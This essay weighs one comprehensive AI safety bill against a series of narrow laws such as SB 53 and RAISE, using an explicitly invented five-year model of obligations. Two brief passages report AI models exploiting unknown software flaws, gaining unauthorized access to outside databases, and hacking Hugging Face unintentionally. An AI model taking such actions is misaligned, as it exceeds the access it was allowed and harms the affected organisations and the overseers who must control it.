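SB 53, the oldest of the narrow laws, is 14 months old. At that age, in the summer of 2025, Colorado's 2024 law and the EU AI Act were both still unamended. Colorado first delayed its law about a month later, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus 17 months after the AI Act was signed. SB 53 will not reach the age at which Colorado repealed its law until September 2027.

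## Does the speed of AI progress favor one route?

Fast AI progress doesn't clearly favor either route. It increases the risk of waiting for a comprehensive bill that may never pass, but also the risk of passing small bills that may not reach the strict obligations in time. In a five-year calculation with invented numbers, a single bill with ten obligations does better on average than a series of small ones, but it loses that lead if nine of the ten obligations start about ten months after it passes.

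### Act early and correct later

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": because AI changes so quickly, legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. They favor a law like SB 53, which makes developers disclose how they manage risks and so gives officials evidence for better rules later. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and expect more legislation to follow. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the expert report behind SB 53, so he is defending an approach he helped design.

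Events since 2025 give this argument some support. Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The group now wants California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. SB 1047 set no limit on such research, so even that broad bill would have needed a follow-up law by 2026.

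A first law can also set a deadline for planning the next one. S. 2938, a Senate bill, would create a federal program to evaluate advanced AI. A cabinet secretary would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the program's findings, according to the text on congress.wiki, but Congress could ignore the plan.

### Strict rules before it is too late

Critics doubt that there will be time for a second bill. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He warned that it could "slam" shut a wide-open policy window, preventing stronger regulation later.

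In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive also argued for several strict obligations together (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "everything is happening faster" and that effective legislation needs at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development.

In September a coalition of advocacy groups sent Senate leaders a shorter list, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The groups' "minimum threshold" for a federal law was safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. It did not include whistleblower protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's earlier paper, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), quotes Newsom's own assessment that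 SB 53 "does a little, not enough," and criticizes the law for offering no systematic way to check whether companies comply.

These critics care more about stringency than breadth. A short bill that gave the government power to halt a dangerous model would satisfy some of them better than a long bill full of disclosure rules. A series of small laws could therefore, in principle, start with the strictest obligation, but legislators in California and New York dropped the strict obligations to get their bills signed.

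Some people who want very strong rules also accept introducing them in stages. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose domestic rules on when American companies may develop AI above a given capability, followed by international agreements. Their previous plan put international coordination first. They describe the new proposals as tentative and the product of about a week's work.

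Their organization, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario in April 2025 that shows the time scale these critics have in mind. *AI 2027* describes AI overtaking the best human AI researchers during 2027. The scenario is only one possible path, so the date could easily be wrong. If it's right, a legislature that passes one small safety law a year has time for one more before that happens.

### Counting obligations over five years

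All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose legislators vote at the end of each year for five years, and every obligation takes effect as soon as it passes. An obligation-year is one obligation in force for one year.

The large bill contains ten obligations and has a 20 percent chance of passing each year until it succeeds. It can be in force during the second year only if it passed in the first, so its expected contribution that year is 20 percent of ten, or two obligation-years. It has a 36 percent chance of being in force during the third year, because it has a 20 percent chance of passing in the first year and a 16 percent chance of failing in the first and passing in the second.

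On the incremental route, legislators vote each year on a new bill with two obligations and a 60 percent chance of passing, so the law gains an expected 1.2 obligations a year.

| Year | Chance that the large bill is in force | Expected obligations from the large bill | Expected obligations from small bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 36% | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 49% | 4.9 | 3.6 |
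| 5 | 59% | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| **Total obligation-years** | | **16.4** | **12.0** |

The large bill leads by 16.4 obligation-years to 12, but the routes tie if its chance of passing is about 14 percent a year. Nobody knows the true chance for a frontier AI bill. Krutz's 28 percent success rate for unattached bills works out to about 15 percent a year over a two-year Congress, which would give the large bill 12.9 obligation-years. That rate is only a rough guide because it covers bills of all sizes.

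The large bill has a 41 percent chance (0.8 to the fourth power) of not passing by the end of the fourth year and so producing no obligations, a risk the average doesn't show. The small bills produce none in only about 3 percent of cases, but they can't produce more than eight by the fifth year. Someone who mainly fears having no rules might choose the small bills despite their lower average, while someone who thinks that only a nearly complete set of rules would prevent a catastrophe might choose the large bill even at worse odds.

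Faster AI progress increases both the large bill's relative lead and its risk of arriving too late, so it doesn't settle the choice between the two routes. If only the first three years matter, the large bill yields 5.6 obligation-years and the small bills 3.6, but the large bill has a 64 percent chance of arriving too late to have any effect, compared with 16 percent for the small ones.

Changing the other assumptions has very different effects:

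- **Repeal.** Suppose legislators might repeal the large law at the end of each year it is in force and never pass it again, while the small laws are safe. A yearly risk of 5 percent, close to the estimate Patashnik cites for federal programs, lowers the large law's total to 15.5. The risk would have to reach about 28 percent a year to produce a tie.
- **Early mistakes.** If 27 percent of the large law's obligations turn out to be useless, while legislators learn enough to design every small law well, the large law's lead disappears. This is the argument for correction in numerical form.
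- **Obligations that work only together.** Suppose no obligation protects anyone until at least six are in force. The small route then needs three successful bills, which it has in 22 percent of cases by the fourth year and 48 percent by the fifth. Its total falls from 12 to 4.4, while the large bill's stays at 16.4.
- **A closing window.** Suppose the large bill's chance is 40 percent in the first year and 5 percent a year afterward. Legislators who try it immediately can expect 17.7 obligation-years. If they spend the first year on a small bill and then switch, they can expect 4.8 from the small bill and 2.9 from the large one.

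The count also gives a disclosure rule the same weight as a power to halt a model. Assuming a steady 1.2 obligations a year may make the incremental route look better than it is, since California added three in 2025 and none in 2026.

### Leaving details to a regulator

A framework law lets legislators avoid both writing ten complete obligations at once and returning every year to add another. The statute sets the aims and powers, and a regulator fills in much of the detail. Legislators make the main bargain in one vote, and officials can add or tighten rules later without another vote.

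The SAFE AI Act would work partly this way. Its clause on limiting the growth of AI capabilities, as Hashim and colleagues quote it, contains no number, so CAISI would have to choose one. They think the bill would, in effect, let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, described the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

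Delegating rulemaking to an agency can lose a bill votes. In a policy framework released earlier in 2026, the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI," as IAPP reports. The administration has since moved toward more oversight of frontier models, so it may now object less.

Legislators can also let a regulator adjust a single number, such as the computing threshold that determines which models a law covers. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations as technology develops. A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission makes under a power in an existing law. Under *Article 97*, this power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. An ordinary sunset clause would instead end the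 power unless legislators acted to renew it.

A fixed computing threshold can cover too many models and still miss some that it should cover. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told the legal news service Out-Law that many models had probably passed the EU's threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's models would also fall below SB 53's higher threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Measuring computing power therefore misses some kinds of risk, though being easy to hijack doesn't make a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

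SB 53 has a weaker provision for updates, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

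The department accepted public comments for its first report until June 1, 2026. If legislators acted on the report in 2027, the new definitions would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the comment period ended. A regulator that could change the threshold itself might need only a few months, though it would also have to consult people and could face a lawsuit.

An earlier draft would have given the attorney general such a power, but legislators removed it to "address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). So a sponsor can't assume that opponents will accept a mild statute and overlook a clause that lets officials widen it later.

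### Start dates and emergency powers

Staged start dates let one bill contain many obligations that take effect at different times. They give companies and regulators time to prepare, and they can soften opposition by delaying costs. The same committee analysis shows that a delay does not always win over opponents. An earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed independent audits until 2030, more than four years after the vote, but legislators still removed them to placate opponents. Illinois later enacted an audit requirement with a delay of only about 18 months, so the length of the delay evidently did not decide whether the audits survived.

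The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to issue halting orders almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, government evaluations and safety standards would generally begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

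To see the effect of such a delay in the five-year example, suppose one of the large bill's ten obligations starts at once and the other nine start 18 months after passage. If the bill passes at the first attempt, it yields 26.5 obligation-years instead of 40. Averaged over all possible passage dates, its total falls from 16.4 to 8.9, below the small bills' 12.

This comparison assumes that small laws take effect as soon as they are signed, but many don't. RAISE will take effect about a year after Hochul signed it. But SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, and even if every small bill took six months to take effect, their total would be 9.6.

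An immediate halting power reduces the harm from a long wait only if officials learn of dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act's timetable, the Secretary could stop a model up to 18 months before the evaluations that might reveal the danger. Until then, the department would depend on other sources, such as incident reports to states and the external auditors that the White House has told frontier developers to hire.

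Congress could also pass an emergency power separately. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited a recent incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face without anyone intending it. A narrow law like this can contain one of the strictest obligations on the list, but the department would still face the same problem of finding out when to act.

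### Separate bills that take effect together

Legislators can vote on several bills separately but make one take effect only if another becomes law. Michigan did this in 2023 with a law on political advertising that uses AI. Under its final section, the act "does not take effect unless House Bill No. 5141" also becomes law (Michigan Legislature, *2023 PA 0264*, 2023). Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a package of four bills on the subject that December, including HB 5141, according to Recording Law's *Michigan AI Laws and Regulation* (2026).

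Such a clause can make a logroll work without trust. In the earlier example, the governor values the safe harbor at 3 and the security standard at −1, and so could sign the first and then veto the second. If the safe harbor takes effect only if the standard becomes law, that veto leaves the governor with 0, while signing both yields 2.

Tied bills may be especially useful where a state constitution limits each bill to one subject, because each bill can still cover its own subject. But every bill needs its own majority, so tying two bills together doesn't help if most legislators oppose one of them. The risk of failure also grows with the number of bills tied together. If four bills each independently have a 90 percent chance of passing and each depends on all the others, the package has only about a 66 percent chance of taking effect.

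New York relied instead on legislators' promise to Hochul that they would amend the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that they introduced the amendments as a separate bill just before the 2026 session began. Hochul took the risk, since the stricter text would have remained law if legislators had broken their promise, but they kept it. Such promises may be easier to trust between a governor and a legislature of the same party who expect to bargain again than between opponents.

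### Can opponents win inside the agency?

Delegation moves part of the political fight from the legislature to the regulator. Companies that failed to stop a statute can ask officials for weak rules, delays or exceptions, and they can also sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so a vague grant of power over AI models is a weak basis for a strict rule.

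A new administration can change AI policy faster than either route. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after it was issued, according to the dates in a note to the US Code on CustomsMobile. A president can't revoke a statute, but his appointees may decline to use the powers it gives them. If CAISI's leaders decided not to limit the growth of AI capabilities, the SAFE AI Act's clause could remain law without restricting anyone.

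These losses could be large. In the five-year example, suppose five of the ten obligations take effect at once and the other five depend on rules that take two years to write. Suppose also an even chance that the regulator never issues those rules. The large bill's total then falls from 16.4 to 9.6. To get back to 16.4, delegation would have to raise the bill's yearly chance of passing from 20 to about 41 percent. To match the small bills' 12, it would have to raise it to about 27 percent.

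The objection is weaker as an argument for leaving everything to the legislature. Without delegation, a sponsor has to win over every veto player again for each update, and any of them can let the law become outdated by doing nothing. The opponents of SB 53 presumably preferred yearly recommendations over regulations because they expected the legislature to change less than the attorney general would.

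Drafters can also limit what opponents gain by stalling. The EU put its threshold of 10^25 operations in the statute, so that test still applies if the Commission never changes it. A growth limit without a number in the statute has no such fallback. According to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, New York charges large developers fees to cover the costs of its new oversight office. This makes it harder to weaken the office by cutting its budget. The three federal bills of late 2026 leave stronger state laws in force, so states could still act if a federal regulator did nothing.
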